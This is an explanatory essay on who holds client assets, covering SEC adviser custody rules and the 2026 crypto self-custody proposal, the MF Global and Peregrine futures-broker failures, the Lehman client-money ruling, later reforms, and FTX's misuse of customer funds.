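An adviser can have custody of client assets unintentionally when the client's agreement with the custodian bank is too broad. The client's contract with the adviser might permit only trading, while the client's contract with the bank tells the bank to follow any instruction from the adviser, including one to pay out cash. The bank follows its own contract. SEC staff called this "inadvertent custody" in 2017 and suggested fixing it with a letter to the bank that limits the adviser to trades settled by delivery versus payment, with written consent from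 both the client and the bank.

In 2018 the SEC staff softened their position. An adviser that has no copy of the custodial agreement, and no reason to know what it permits, can ignore inadvertent custody unless it recommended, requested or required that custodian. This saves advisers from tracking down thousands of contracts they never signed. However, an employee who planned to steal the client's money would have good reason to read the agreement, and the money is just as exposed whether or not the adviser has read it.

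### Trades that don't settle against payment

Ordinary trading authority does not count as custody. The SEC reasoned in 2003 that trades settle by delivery versus payment, so an adviser who can only trade has no easy way to withdraw client assets.

That reasoning doesn't fit every asset. Suppose an adviser buys a $1 million share of a corporate loan. The custodian may wire the money on the adviser's instruction, while the paperwork transferring the loan is completed separately, perhaps days later. A dishonest adviser could invent the loan and have the money wired to a company it owns. Some privately offered securities raise a similar problem, because the adviser may be able to instruct the firm that keeps the issuer's register of owners without involving the custodian.

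In February 2023 the SEC proposed, in *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets*, to count discretionary authority as custody. Carlton Fields' *SEC Proposes to Remake Advisers Act Custody Rule for a Modern World* explains that the agency no longer believed trades settling without simultaneous payment were rare enough to ignore. But according to BCLP's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Expansion of Custody Rule*, the proposal would have exempted an adviser from the surprise examination if its discretion covered only assets that settle exclusively by delivery versus payment and are held by a qualified custodian.

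Gensler argued that the change would help stop advisers from misusing or losing clients' assets. He also said that Congress had given the SEC wider powers over custody in 2010 partly because of Madoff. The industry mostly disliked the change. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, told PLANADVISER it would be a "major departure" from how the rule treated discretionary advice. The group also objected to expanding the rule from funds and securities to everything in a client's portfolio, including derivatives and real estate. Peirce, an SEC commissioner, expected significant difficulties with the treatment of discretionary trading, regardless of how the trades settled, and worried about costs for small advisers.

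The critics seem right about an adviser that only trades listed shares through a client's bank. The proposal would have treated it as having custody of every account without giving it any new ability to take money. Their case is much weaker for loans and private securities, where an adviser can use trading authority to withdraw cash. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, as Bressler's *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back* recounts, so the gap for those assets remains.

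By contrast, the SEC's proposal of 1 October 2026 aims to let advisers trade client assets at their discretion without triggering the heavier custody requirements (Shaw 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*). For most share and bond trading, this would probably reduce clients' protection very little. The risk is in trades where cash leaves the client's account before the asset arrives. A rule based only on how each type of asset settles would address that risk better than one that treats all discretionary trading alike, whether strictly or leniently.

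### Advisers that hold the signing keys

The same proposal, Release IA-7023, contains the exception for self-custody of crypto assets by advisers. Whoever has a crypto asset's signing key, a secret number, can move the asset, usually irreversibly. The SEC's term is confusing because crypto investors normally use "self-custody" to mean holding their own keys, while here the adviser holds the key and the client doesn't.

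Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), by a blogger who owns bitcoin and is openly sceptical of the SEC, goes through the release in detail. The adviser would have to determine in writing, at the outset and every quarter after that, that no qualified custodian is available for the asset. It would also have to document its expertise and get an internal control report from an outside accountant. Two people would have to authorise every transaction. The adviser would keep each client's assets at blockchain addresses it uses for nobody else, and quarterly statements would include the address so that clients could look up the balance.

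The separate addresses improve on a pooled account. A client could check at any hour that the assets exist without relying on the adviser's figures, which would make a fabrication like Madoff's much harder. But a public balance doesn't show who has the key, so an adviser could point a client to a stranger's address. This is one reason the accountant's report still matters.

Checking a balance also does not stop a theft, and the safeguards against theft itself are weaker. Both people who authorise a transfer can work for the adviser. The SEC's 2009 rulemaking cites Stratum Wealth Management, whose sole owner allegedly took more than $400,000 from a client's account for personal expenses and falsified the statements. In a firm like that, the second signatory would be the owner's employee. The adviser also judges for itself whether a qualified custodian is available, and whether it may hold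 the assets depends on that judgment.

The SEC considered splitting the key between the adviser and the client so that neither could move the assets alone. This is close to the ideal of separate custody, since the adviser could propose any trade but would need the client's consent to complete it. Bureaucracy Times reports that the SEC agreed this would reduce the risk of unauthorised transfers by the adviser. The SEC still rejected the idea, and the proposed rule would forbid the adviser to share key material with anyone outside the firm, including the client.

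The agency gave three reasons. A client who loses a share could lose the assets permanently. Clients may also be careless about security in ways that a rule for advisers can't fix. And waiting for the client's approval could slow down an adviser who trades often, causing the client to miss opportunities. The blogger accepts that the first two concern safety, but argues that the third is only about the adviser's strategy.

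That is a little unfair, because a missed sale in a falling market costs the client money. But dividing the key into three shares would partly answer the first two objections. The client, the adviser and an independent firm would each hold one share, and any two shares could move the assets. If the client lost their share, the other two holders could recover the assets, and a thief who stole only the client's share could not move them. The adviser could still steal by colluding with the independent firm, and the client could be slow to answer. Even so, this arrangement seems better than leaving every share with the adviser, at least for clients who hold assets for years and rarely trade. The ban on sharing key material outside the firm would rule it out.

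The proposal offers clients some protection if the adviser fails. Each client and adviser would agree in writing to treat the crypto as a financial asset under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, with the adviser as the securities intermediary. Clients would then have the same protection from the adviser's creditors as investors in shares, but that protection would be just as weak once the assets are gone.

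### The case for the proposal, and its cost

Supporters argue that the existing rule keeps clients out of legitimate investments. In Asset Servicing Times' *US SEC proposes amendments for custody of cryptoassets rules*, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins says the proposal gives advisers a compliant route where none existed. SEC Commissioner Uyeda (2025) had already complained that advisers were forcing all client crypto into qualified custody and giving up investments that didn't fit. According to Bureaucracy Times, the SEC acknowledges in the release that earlier Commission action and staff statements contributed to the shortage of custodians.

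But custodians have been getting easier to find. In September 2025 SEC staff said they would not object if advisers kept client crypto with state-chartered trust companies that met certain requirements, as Akin Gump's *SEC Allows State-Chartered Trust Companies to Serve as Crypto Custodians* (2025) describes. If more of these companies enter the business, advisers should need the exception less often. A quarterly finding would in principle force an adviser to give up the keys once a custodian becomes available, but an adviser that has spent heavily on its own system has an incentive not to search thoroughly for one.

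The SEC estimates that self-custody would cost an adviser about $434,000 a year. For an adviser with $50 million of clients' crypto, that is almost 0.9 per cent of the assets annually, before any fee for investing them. The option therefore probably suits large or specialised firms, unless small ones skimp on safeguards.

The SEC estimates that over ten years the whole proposal would have monetised costs of about $4.06 billion in present value, using a 3 per cent discount rate, and monetised benefits of roughly $1.5 million. The benefits figure leaves out the main intended benefit, access to more investments, which the SEC said it could not quantify. The SEC also acknowledged that the risk of misappropriation is lower with a qualified custodian than with the adviser.

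None of this is in force. The Defiant's *SEC Crypto Custody Rewrite Enters White House Review* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review on 25 August 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds* lists a public comment deadline of 7 December 2026. The SEC could still adopt a split key or narrow the exception in the final rule.

### Evidence on adviser fraud

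It would help to know how much theft independent custody and surprise examinations actually prevent. The best-known studies of adviser misconduct measure something nearby.

In *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers* (2012), Stephen Dimmock and William Gerken tested whether information in the disclosure forms that advisers filed with the SEC between 2001 and 2010, such as past violations and conflicts of interest, predicted which firms would later turn out to be frauds. An investor who avoided the 5 per cent of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29 per cent of the fraud cases and over 40 per cent of the dollar losses. These predictions are useful for choosing an adviser, but they don't show what would happen if a risky firm were made to use an outside custodian, because firms that hold client assets differ from other firms in many ways.

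A study by Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar (2019) provides better evidence of cause and effect. After the financial crisis, Congress moved mid-sized advisers, broadly those managing between $25 million and $100 million, from SEC oversight to state regulators. The researchers compared them with advisers that stayed under the SEC. Client complaints against the advisers that moved rose by 30 to 40 per cent of the usual rate, and rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources. This suggests that outside checking restrains advisers. But these advisers changed regulators entirely, and many of the complaints concerned bad advice rather than missing money, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to custody.

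The effect of the surprise examination itself would be hard to measure even with good data, because researchers see only detected frauds. Suppose 100 advisers are stealing and regulators catch 20 of them. If a new examination deters half of the thieves and doubles the detection rate to 40 per cent, regulators catch 20 of the remaining 50, and the examination appears to have had no effect.

The cost of surprise examinations is easier to observe than the benefit. A small group of advisers interviewed by GAO in 2013 reported paying between $3,500 and $31,000 for one. At $31,000 each, examinations would pay for themselves if they prevented one theft the size of Stratum's each year for about every 13 advisers examined. Whether they prevent that many is unknown and surely varies by adviser. They should be worth the most where the adviser or a related firm holds the assets, because the accountant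 may be the only outsider who checks the books against the actual assets.

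## Brokers that hold customers' money: MF Global, Peregrine and Lehman

Most investment advisers can manage customers' money without holding it, but futures brokers usually hold it because the trades they arrange need collateral every day. A futures contract commits two parties to trade something, such as wheat, at a fixed price on a later date. A farmer who sells wheat futures to lock in a price pays collateral, called margin, to a broker. The broker passes margin on to a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their contracts. If the price rises, the farmer's contract loses money and the clearing house demands more margin from the broker, who has to pay even if the farmer hasn't paid yet.

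The broker decides where customers' money goes, controls the bank accounts that hold it and records each customer's share. US law requires the broker to segregate this money from its own. But the amount it owes customers changes whenever prices move, so in practice the broker itself calculates how much to segregate.

### Calculating the segregated amount

Suppose a broker owes its futures customers $5.0 billion and has $5.4 billion in segregated accounts. The extra $0.4 billion is the broker's own money, which it keeps there as a cushion against late payments and price moves and may withdraw. One morning its treasury department takes out $0.6 billion for the firm's own trades, expecting to return it by evening.

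| | Owed to customers | In segregated accounts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | $5.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $0.4 billion excess |
| After the withdrawal | $5.0 billion | $4.8 billion | $0.2 billion shortfall |
| Evening, if the money returns | $5.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $0.4 billion excess |
| Evening, if it does not | $5.0 billion | $4.8 billion | $0.2 billion shortfall |

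The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, explains in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* against the broker MF Global that a broker must have enough money in its segregated accounts at all times. But the broker calculates whether it does only as of the close of each business day, and has until noon the next day to finish. In the example, the broker breaks the law as soon as the money leaves. The calculation will miss the shortfall if the money returns by the close of business; otherwise, the broker may not find out until noon the next day.

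The bank can't tell from the account's title that it should stop the withdrawal. The broker is entitled to the first $0.4 billion of the transfer but not the last $0.2 billion, and only the broker's own records show that limit.

### How MF Global came to depend on customer accounts

MF Global was one of the world's leading futures brokers. It had about 36,000 futures customers, including farm co-operatives, according to staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2012), who investigated its collapse for a year. Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey, became chief executive in March 2010 and set out to turn the firm into an investment bank.

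Under Corzine, MF Global bought $6.3 billion of European government bonds with borrowed money. It pledged the bonds as security for the loans, which it planned to repay when the bonds matured. It could record a profit on these trades immediately, but the profit brought in little cash. As the European debt crisis worsened, the firm had to post more and more margin.

A gap in the segregation rules made customers' money look like a source of that cash. A broker had to set aside everything it owed customers trading on US exchanges, but it could choose between two ways to calculate the amount for customers trading on foreign exchanges. Giddens (2012), the trustee who liquidated the firm, described both to a Senate committee in *Testimony of James W. Giddens*.

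Under the net liquidating method, the broker set aside each customer's whole balance. Under the alternative method, it set aside roughly the margin that the customer's positions required, adjusted for gains and losses. If a customer had $100,000 with the broker and positions that needed $30,000 of margin, with no gains or losses so far, the first method required the broker to set aside $100,000 and the second only $30,000. Under the second method, the broker could use the other $70,000 in its own business, and the customer had little more than a promise that it would be repaid.

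In the summer of 2011, Corzine asked for a review of every possible source of cash. MF Global's finance chief concluded that using foreign-trading customers' money overnight was legal but risky. On her recommendation, the firm adopted a stricter policy of using that money overnight only if it had at least as much of its own money in the US customer accounts.

The firm soon broke this policy, on at least five business days in October. The CFTC alleged that on 6 October Corzine told a treasury employee that the firm would do all it could to avoid drawing on its bank credit line the next day, even if that meant going "negative" in the customer accounts. The finance chief had already worried about how much authority she really had. According to CFO magazine, she asked the assistant treasurer "What if I say no?" in July, when she was unhappy about a $100 million overnight loan from the futures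 business.

### The last week of October 2011

On Monday 24 October, the rating agency Moody's cut MF Global's credit rating. The next day the firm announced a quarterly loss of more than $191 million. Customers withdrew money, and clearing houses and trading partners demanded more collateral. By Wednesday the firm was asking for the last $303 million of a $1.2 billion credit line.

MF Global's treasury had regularly lent the excess in the customer accounts to other parts of the firm. These transfers had been below $50 million, according to the Office of James W. Giddens (2012). They grew much larger as other sources of cash ran out, apparently because staff assumed the money would be back by the end of the day. On Wednesday 26 October, the assistant treasurer, Edith O'Brien, authorised $615 million in transfers.

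The same day, MF Global reported to regulators that its customer accounts had held about $1 billion more on Tuesday evening than the alternative method required. But House Financial Services Committee staff found that the firm's internal records showed only $21.5 million of its own money in those accounts. Nearly all of the reported excess therefore belonged to customers, though the rules didn't require the firm to set it aside.

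By Wednesday evening, the accounts for customers trading on US exchanges were short.

| Close of business | What MF Global reported | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 26 October | $116 million excess | $298 million shortfall |
| Thursday 27 October | More than $200 million excess | $413 million shortfall |
| Friday 28 October | Draft showing a $952 million shortfall | About $900 million shortfall |

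The Wednesday figure was wrong because the firm had failed to record $415 million of outgoing transfers properly. On Friday morning, its regulatory staff calculated a shortfall of over $300 million for Thursday. As the noon deadline approached, a treasury accountant mistakenly told them that the firm had recorded five transactions, totalling $540 million, incorrectly. They added the $540 million back by hand without seeing supporting documents and sent regulators a report showing an excess.

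On Thursday, BNY Mellon asked whether moving $325 million out of a customer account would comply with the rules. According to the CFTC, O'Brien replied that the money was "not required to be segregated intra-day", which was untrue. On Friday, JPMorgan refused to help MF Global sell bonds until it repaid overdrafts in London. O'Brien moved $200 million from a customer account at JPMorgan to one of MF Global's own accounts, and sent $175 million from there to London. JPMorgan noticed where the money had come from and asked for a signed assurance that the transfers were lawful, but nobody at MF Global ever signed it.

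The banks asked the right question, but they had to ask the firm that wanted the money, because only its records held the answer.

Over the weekend, MF Global tried to sell itself to another broker while its staff told regulators that the shortfall was probably an accounting error. At about 2 a.m. on Monday 31 October, the staff admitted that the money was missing. The buyer withdrew, and MF Global's parent company filed for bankruptcy that day.

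### What managers knew

The investigators disagree somewhat about how deliberate this was. The CFTC alleged that O'Brien knew by Wednesday evening that the accounts were short and kept approving transfers. It quoted recorded calls, including one in which she said the only place she had the $175 million "was in seg", meaning the customer accounts. The trustee said in preliminary findings that staff may not have immediately known about the shortfall. The House staff noted that when O'Brien sent the money to London, she hadn't yet received Thursday's calculation, and the latest official figure still showed an excess.

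The CFTC's complaint accused Corzine of failing to supervise the firm and of either not acting in good faith or knowingly inducing its violations. But it did not allege that he ordered customer money diverted or that anyone told him outright about it, as Fortune's *New evidence emerges in Corzine case* (2013) noted. The case ended in 2017, when Corzine agreed to a $5 million penalty and a ban on registering with the CFTC, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7508-17* (2017). O'Brien's penalty was $500,000.

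By Friday, the calls seem to me hard to explain as mere confusion. But Wednesday's shortfall could have happened without any intent to steal. The firm was making very large transfers against a cushion that it couldn't measure until the next day. In October it made 840 cash transactions of more than $10 million each, totalling about $327 billion, through 47 bank accounts.

### Where the $1.6 billion was

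The total shortfall in customer money was about $1.6 billion, of which around $900 million was missing from the accounts for trading on US exchanges. Early on Monday, O'Brien gave the finance chief a breakdown of $909 million: loans made during the day to the firm's securities business, other customers' money used to pay that business's departing clients, and the $175 million sent to London.

The other $700 million or so was at the firm's London affiliate, where it supported customers' trades on foreign exchanges. Under the US calculation, the accounts for these customers had about $4 million more than the firm owed them. But the US trustee could not distribute the money, because the affiliate had also failed and its administrators disputed whether English law treated the money as belonging to customers.

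The alternative method did not directly create the $900 million shortfall, which was in accounts where the method didn't apply. But Giddens argued that the method let the firm believe it was complying "with hundreds of millions of dollars to spare". The House staff also thought the method made customer accounts a more tempting source of cash and left less room for mistakes. Both claims are plausible, although a firm this short of money might have used the accounts anyway.

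MF Global customers trading on US exchanges had received 72 per cent of their money by early 2012 and about 80 per cent after a further payment that summer. By June 2013 they had received 89 per cent, while those trading on foreign exchanges had received only 18 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform*. The CFTC's *Release Number 6776-13* (2013) reports that later in 2013 the trustee got court permission to repay customers in full, using the firm's general estate to cover the shortfall, which left less for its other creditors. Customers who needed margin in November 2011 still went months or years without the use of their money.

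### Peregrine's forged bank statements

Peregrine Financial Group, a smaller futures broker in Iowa, failed in July 2012. Unlike MF Global's records, Peregrine's were consistent, because its owner and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, forged the bank statements that everyone else used to check them.

In a signed confession, Wasendorf wrote that he had been stealing from customers and that the forgeries began nearly 20 years earlier. The bank's statements came directly to him by post. According to the extract in slides by Fox (2012), he made counterfeits "within a few hours" and gave them to the accounting department. The accountants could then reconcile Peregrine's books with the counterfeits.

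The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, also checked the balances by mailing confirmation forms addressed to the bank. But the forms went to a post office box that had nothing to do with the bank, as Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds* describes. Wasendorf filled in false balances, forged the signatures and mailed the forms back. He also deceived Peregrine's auditor with forged confirmations. The firm's audited accounts for 2011 overstated its bank balances by more than $215 million, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 6675-13* (2013).

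In 2012 the NFA pressed him to let it confirm balances electronically, directly with the bank, and he eventually agreed. On 9 July he attempted suicide and left the confession. The CFTC sued him and the firm the next day, and a judge later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) attributes the end of the fraud to electronic confirmation. Its source, Brian Fox, founded the company that provided the service, so he had an interest in crediting it, but the timing supports him. The bank had an accurate, independent record all along. Wasendorf could hide the theft only by controlling how that record reached the people checking it, and electronic confirmation removed that control.

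### Lehman and the customers whose money was never segregated

When a broker fails with a shortfall in customers' money, someone has to decide which customers bear the loss. The best-known ruling on this concerns Lehman Brothers International (Europe), the London broker of the US investment bank Lehman Brothers. The London broker went into administration, a UK insolvency procedure, at 7:56 a.m. on Monday 15 September 2008.

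At the time, UK rules let a broker receive client money into its own bank account and move the required amount to segregated accounts once a day. The rules called this the "alternative approach", but it was unrelated to the US alternative method. Lehman made its last transfer on Friday morning, based on Thursday evening's figures. Client money that arrived on Friday was still in the broker's own account when Lehman failed.

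Lehman recognised that it should segregate about $2.17 billion for clients, but its affiliates later claimed more than $3 billion in client money that it had never set aside, according to Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court decision on Lehman client money opens the door for recovery* (2012). Lehman had also placed about $1 billion of segregated money with a Lehman bank in Germany, which failed too.

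Suppose the broker owes Anna and Ben 100 each. It segregated 100 for Anna and nothing for Ben, so the pool of client money holds 100. Under the contributions basis, clients share the pool according to what the broker actually segregated for each of them, while under the claims basis they share it according to what the broker should have segregated.

| | Anna receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|
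| Contributions basis | 100 | 0 |
| Claims basis | 50 | 50 |

The UK Supreme Court chose the claims basis in February 2012, by three votes to two. All the judges agreed that the broker holds client money in trust from the moment it arrives, even in the broker's own account. They also held, again by three to two, that any client money identifiable in that account should join the pool. If the administrators find 40 of Ben's money there, the pool grows to 140 and Anna and Ben receive 70 each. If the pool had contained only segregated money, shared on the contributions basis, Anna would have received 100 and Ben would have had to trace the 40 himself.

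According to the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (In Administration)* (2012), the majority reasoned that the rules existed to protect all clients and that the wording was open to either reading. The majority thought it arbitrary for a client's protection to depend on whether the broker had done its job.

Lord Walker, who dissented, thought the result turned investment banking into a bigger "lottery" than its harshest opponents had imagined. A client whose money the broker had properly segregated would lose much of it to people it had never heard of. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* similarly said that clients who took care to have their money segregated could lose out to those who hadn't. The first judge to hear the case, Mr Justice Briggs, had also favoured the contributions basis, partly because administrators could pay clients faster if they didn't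 have to work out what the broker should have done.

The majority's answer seems fairer for two ordinary clients. Neither Anna nor Ben can easily watch the broker's daily transfers, so it's hard to say that Ben deserves to lose everything. The majority's answer is less convincing when the unsegregated claims come from the broker's own affiliates, which could presumably find out more easily how the group handled money.

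If Lehman had segregated the full $2.17 billion, the German bank had repaid nothing and the administrators had found no more client money, the pool would have been $1.17 billion. On the contributions basis, the segregated clients would have got about 54 per cent. On the claims basis, if the affiliates' $3 billion of claims were all valid, everyone would have got about 23 per cent. The London broker turned out to have enough other assets for the administrators to pay ordinary creditors in full, with interest, but nobody could rely on that in 2008.

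### Reforms to futures brokers

The US reforms addressed MF Global's late calculations and Peregrine's forged balances. In August 2012, Giddens (2012) told the Senate Agriculture Committee that he supported new industry rules that the CFTC had recently approved. The rules abolished the alternative method, so brokers had to set aside the full balances of customers trading on foreign exchanges. Brokers also had to send their segregation calculations to the NFA every day.

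Under another of these rules, a broker needs a senior manager's written approval to withdraw more than 25 per cent of the excess for anything other than customers' benefit, and it must notify the NFA. In the earlier example, the excess is $0.4 billion, so the treasury would need approval to take out more than $0.1 billion. At MF Global, senior managers were themselves looking for cash, so requiring their approval might not have prevented much. The notice to the NFA seems more useful, because an outsider learns of a large withdrawal without waiting for the next day's calculation.

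After Peregrine, the NFA and CME Group, which runs futures exchanges and supervises some brokers, began collecting account balances from banks electronically every day and comparing them with brokers' reports. This makes a balance much harder to forge, but it confirms only how much the broker has, not how much it owes customers. If the accounts hold $4.8 billion and the broker understates its debt to customers as $4.7 billion, the bank will confirm the $4.8 billion and the report will show an excess. Catching the understatement requires checking the broker's customer ledger, for example by asking a sample of customers whether their balances are right.

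In 2013 the CFTC also adopted rules on residual interest, which is the broker's own money in the customer accounts. Suppose one customer has $70 more than their positions require and another is $20 short of margin. Because their money is pooled, the first customer's money is in effect supporting the second customer's trades. The broker must therefore have at least $20 of its own money in the account by 6 p.m. on the next business day and keep it there until the second customer pays.

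In 2015 the CFTC dropped a plan to move this deadline earlier automatically, after brokers and farm groups argued that the change would force customers to pay margin in advance. Keeping the later deadline leaves customers exposed to one another for up to a day, but paying in advance would have given brokers even more customer money to hold.

Giddens suggested going further by making senior officers personally liable for a shortfall, without proof of intent and even if they had delegated the work. This would have avoided the argument over what Corzine knew. It could also punish an executive for a clerk's honest mistake, but executives decide how much to spend on systems that prevent such mistakes, and MF Global had spent too little.

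### Rule 15c3-3 for securities brokers

Brokers that hold customers' shares and cash follow a different SEC rule, Rule 15c3-3, adopted in 1972. It requires them to keep possession or control of shares that customers have fully paid for. They may use cash from some customers to finance loans to other customers, but must put any remaining cash in a special reserve account at a bank.

Suppose customers have $10 billion in cash with a broker, which has lent $7 billion to other customers to buy shares. The broker can count the loans towards what it owes, but only after reducing their value by 3 per cent, to $6.79 billion, so it must keep the remaining $3.21 billion in the reserve account. It can't use the customers' cash to buy European bonds for itself.

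Until recently, most large brokers calculated this amount once a week, usually as of Friday's close, and made any deposit by the following Tuesday morning. If a customer's $1 billion arrived on a Monday, it might not reach the reserve account for eight days. With a daily calculation, it should get there that Wednesday.

The largest brokers had to start calculating their reserves daily on 30 June 2026, six months later than the SEC first planned. According to FINRA's *Daily Customer and Broker-Dealer Proprietary Account (PAB) Reserve Computations*, the requirement covers brokers whose total credits, broadly the cash they owe to customers and other brokers, averaged at least $500 million over their last 12 month-end reports. They may skip federal holidays, Good Friday and certain days next to holidays, such as the Friday after Thanksgiving.

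In return for calculating daily, brokers may reduce the value of customer loans by 2 per cent instead of 3, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Extends Compliance Deadline for Recent Amendments*. In the example, this lowers the required reserve from $3.21 billion to $3.14 billion. Giving up $70 million of reserve for a much shorter delay looks like a good trade for customers. But the calculation still happens after the fact, so it would not stop a transfer during the day.

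MF Global was also a securities broker. On the morning of its bankruptcy, it moved about $220 million from its securities customers' reserve account to the futures accounts, despite the SEC's warning against doing so. It believed the money was excess, but if its calculation had been wrong, the transfer would have filled part of the shortfall in the futures accounts by creating one in the securities customers' account.

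Securities customers are also protected by the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, an industry-funded body that covers up to $500,000 per customer if a failed broker can't return their assets. Futures customers had no such fund when MF Global failed. Giddens calculated that more than two-thirds of the customers who filed claims together held no more than $200 million in their accounts. A modest fund could have repaid them within days.

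### Whether brokers should hold the money at all

Investment funds largely avoid these problems by using an independent custodian, but that is harder in futures trading. The broker has to pay the clearing house if a customer doesn't, so it reasonably wants collateral it can use immediately. A separate bank account for every farmer would cost money, and a delayed payment could force the broker to close the farmer's position at a bad price.

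Brokers would probably also charge higher commissions if they couldn't earn interest on customers' balances. Interest, mainly on customers' margin, made up about 20 per cent of MF Global's revenue in the second quarter of 2011. And large shortfalls in segregated accounts are rare, so the case for a costly change would rest on a small number of bad failures.

On the other hand, the arrangement gives customers the least protection when a broker is failing, which is when they need it most. A healthy broker has little reason to touch their money, but the managers of a failing one may see a choice between borrowing it for a few hours and going bankrupt, and can persuade themselves that they will return it by evening. They also control the calculation that would show whether the money is missing. Crypto exchanges later combined the same roles, often with fewer rules.

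Brokers have a much stronger case for holding margin than for holding the rest of a customer's money. In the earlier example, the customer had $100,000 with the broker but needed only $30,000 of margin. The other $70,000 could stay at a bank in the customer's name, with a standing instruction to pay the broker's margin calls up to a daily limit. The broker would lose some interest, and a very large margin call might still exceed the limit. The bank would also need a way to check that a margin call was real, perhaps by confirming it with the clearing house. This seems worth the trouble for a customer with a large spare balance, but a protection fund would probably be cheaper for a farmer with $5,000 at the broker.

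## Crypto exchanges that were their own custodians: FTX and Celsius

A crypto exchange usually matches its customers' trades, holds their coins and cash, and keeps the only full record of who owns what. When a customer deposits a bitcoin, the coin goes to a wallet whose signing key the exchange controls, and the exchange adds one bitcoin to the customer's balance in its database. If the customer sells it to another customer, the exchange updates both balances in the database without making a transfer on the blockchain, the public record of crypto transfers.

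FTX opened in May 2019 under Sam Bankman-Fried and reported that it held about $15 billion in assets by 2021. Bankman-Fried also owned 90 per cent of Alameda Research, a firm that traded crypto for its own profit and was one of FTX's main customers. The two companies shared offices and staff, and he made the final decisions at both, although he told the public that they were separate.

### How customers' dollars reached Alameda

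FTX had no bank account for customers' money when it opened, according to the CFTC's (2023) complaint against Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. FTX told customers to wire dollars to accounts that Alameda owned, and Alameda's staff then credited the customers by hand in FTX's database. A customer who sent $10,000 saw a balance of $10,000 on the FTX website, while Alameda had the cash and could spend it.

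One bank refused to open an account for FTX without extensive checks and a licence, according to U.S. Department of Justice charges against Ryan Salame, another executive. In August 2020 Bankman-Fried responded by ordering that a new company be set up, North Dimension, with a name that hid its connection to Alameda. Customers' dollars then went into North Dimension's account, whose title did not identify them as client money.

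In 2021 FTX drew up a "payment agent" agreement, under which Alameda supposedly received and paid out customers' money on FTX's behalf. FTX backdated it to June 2019, and Bankman-Fried signed it for both companies. Even a genuine agreement would have done little to protect customers, because Bankman-Fried controlled both the agent and the company that was supposed to supervise it.

FTX's database recorded these deposits in an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com". ("Fiat" is the crypto industry's word for government-issued money.) According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023) against Singh, his engineers calculated in mid-2022 that more than $8 billion of this debt was Alameda's. When they moved that sum to a different account, the software began charging Alameda interest. Singh was then instructed to move it again, and he moved it to an account that Bankman-Fried later called "our Korean friend's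 account", which was charged no interest and had no obvious link to Alameda.

Singh's team also tried to separate FTX's assets from Alameda's, but gave up after several months, partly because nobody had documented where the money in various accounts came from. Bankman-Fried had once written that the group would "sometimes find $50m of assets lying around", according to Molly White, who writes a crypto newsletter.

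### The settings that let Alameda take coins

Alameda could also withdraw other customers' assets directly from FTX because Singh and Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, had changed how the software treated Alameda's account.

| Situation | Ordinary customer | Alameda |
|---|---|---|
| A withdrawal would take the balance below zero | The software refuses | The software allows it, without collateral |
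| The customer wants to borrow | Collateral limits the amount | The limit is about $65 billion |
| The customer's collateral falls too low | The software sells the customer's positions | The software sells nothing |

Suppose an ordinary customer had $100, borrowed $300 and bought $400 of bitcoin. If the price fell by 20 per cent, the bitcoin would be worth $320 and the customer's own stake only $20. FTX's software would sell the bitcoin around that point, so that the lender got the $300 back. Alameda could keep its position while its stake fell below zero, and could still withdraw more. Alameda's loans came from other customers' deposits, so those customers bore the loss.

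Some of this code was written for innocent reasons. Singh wrote the negative-balance feature in 2019 to record debts to FTX in accounts that didn't trade. Alameda also had a legitimate need for access to FTX's wallets, because FTX let customers deposit dollars and withdraw stablecoins, which are tokens meant to stay worth one dollar each, and Alameda converted one to the other. But nobody limited the access to that purpose, so Alameda could also use it to empty the exchange.

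In May and June 2022, crypto prices fell sharply and Alameda's lenders demanded repayment. Bankman-Fried told Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, to repay them with money from FTX. She testified at his trial that Alameda took about $14 billion from customers in all and returned some of it. On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw, and on 11 November FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy.

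Ellison, Singh and Wang pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. A jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). The judge sentenced him to 25 years. An appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order on 12 June 2026, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

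### What customers were owed and what they received

John Ray, who took over as FTX's chief executive in the bankruptcy, published two reports on the exchange in 2023. According to the crypto news outlet Unchained, he estimated in the second that FTX owed customers $8.7 billion when it failed, and that more than $6.4 billion of this was cash and stablecoins that the group had misappropriated. By then Ray's team had recovered about $7 billion in liquid assets, according to Huang and Pettigrove (2023).

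The estate then did much better than expected, mainly because crypto prices recovered and some of Bankman-Fried's investments rose in value. For example, an investment of $500 million in the AI company Anthropic was sold for more than $1.3 billion. Customers with claims of up to $50,000 began receiving about 119 per cent of their claims in February 2025. By the end of September 2025, customers with larger claims had received 78 per cent if they used the international exchange and 95 per cent if they used the smaller US exchange.

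Those percentages depend heavily on the valuation date. The bankruptcy court valued every claim in dollars at prices on 11 November 2022, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. A customer who had one bitcoin at FTX therefore received about $20,000 in early 2025, enough to buy roughly a fifth of a bitcoin at the price then of about $95,000.

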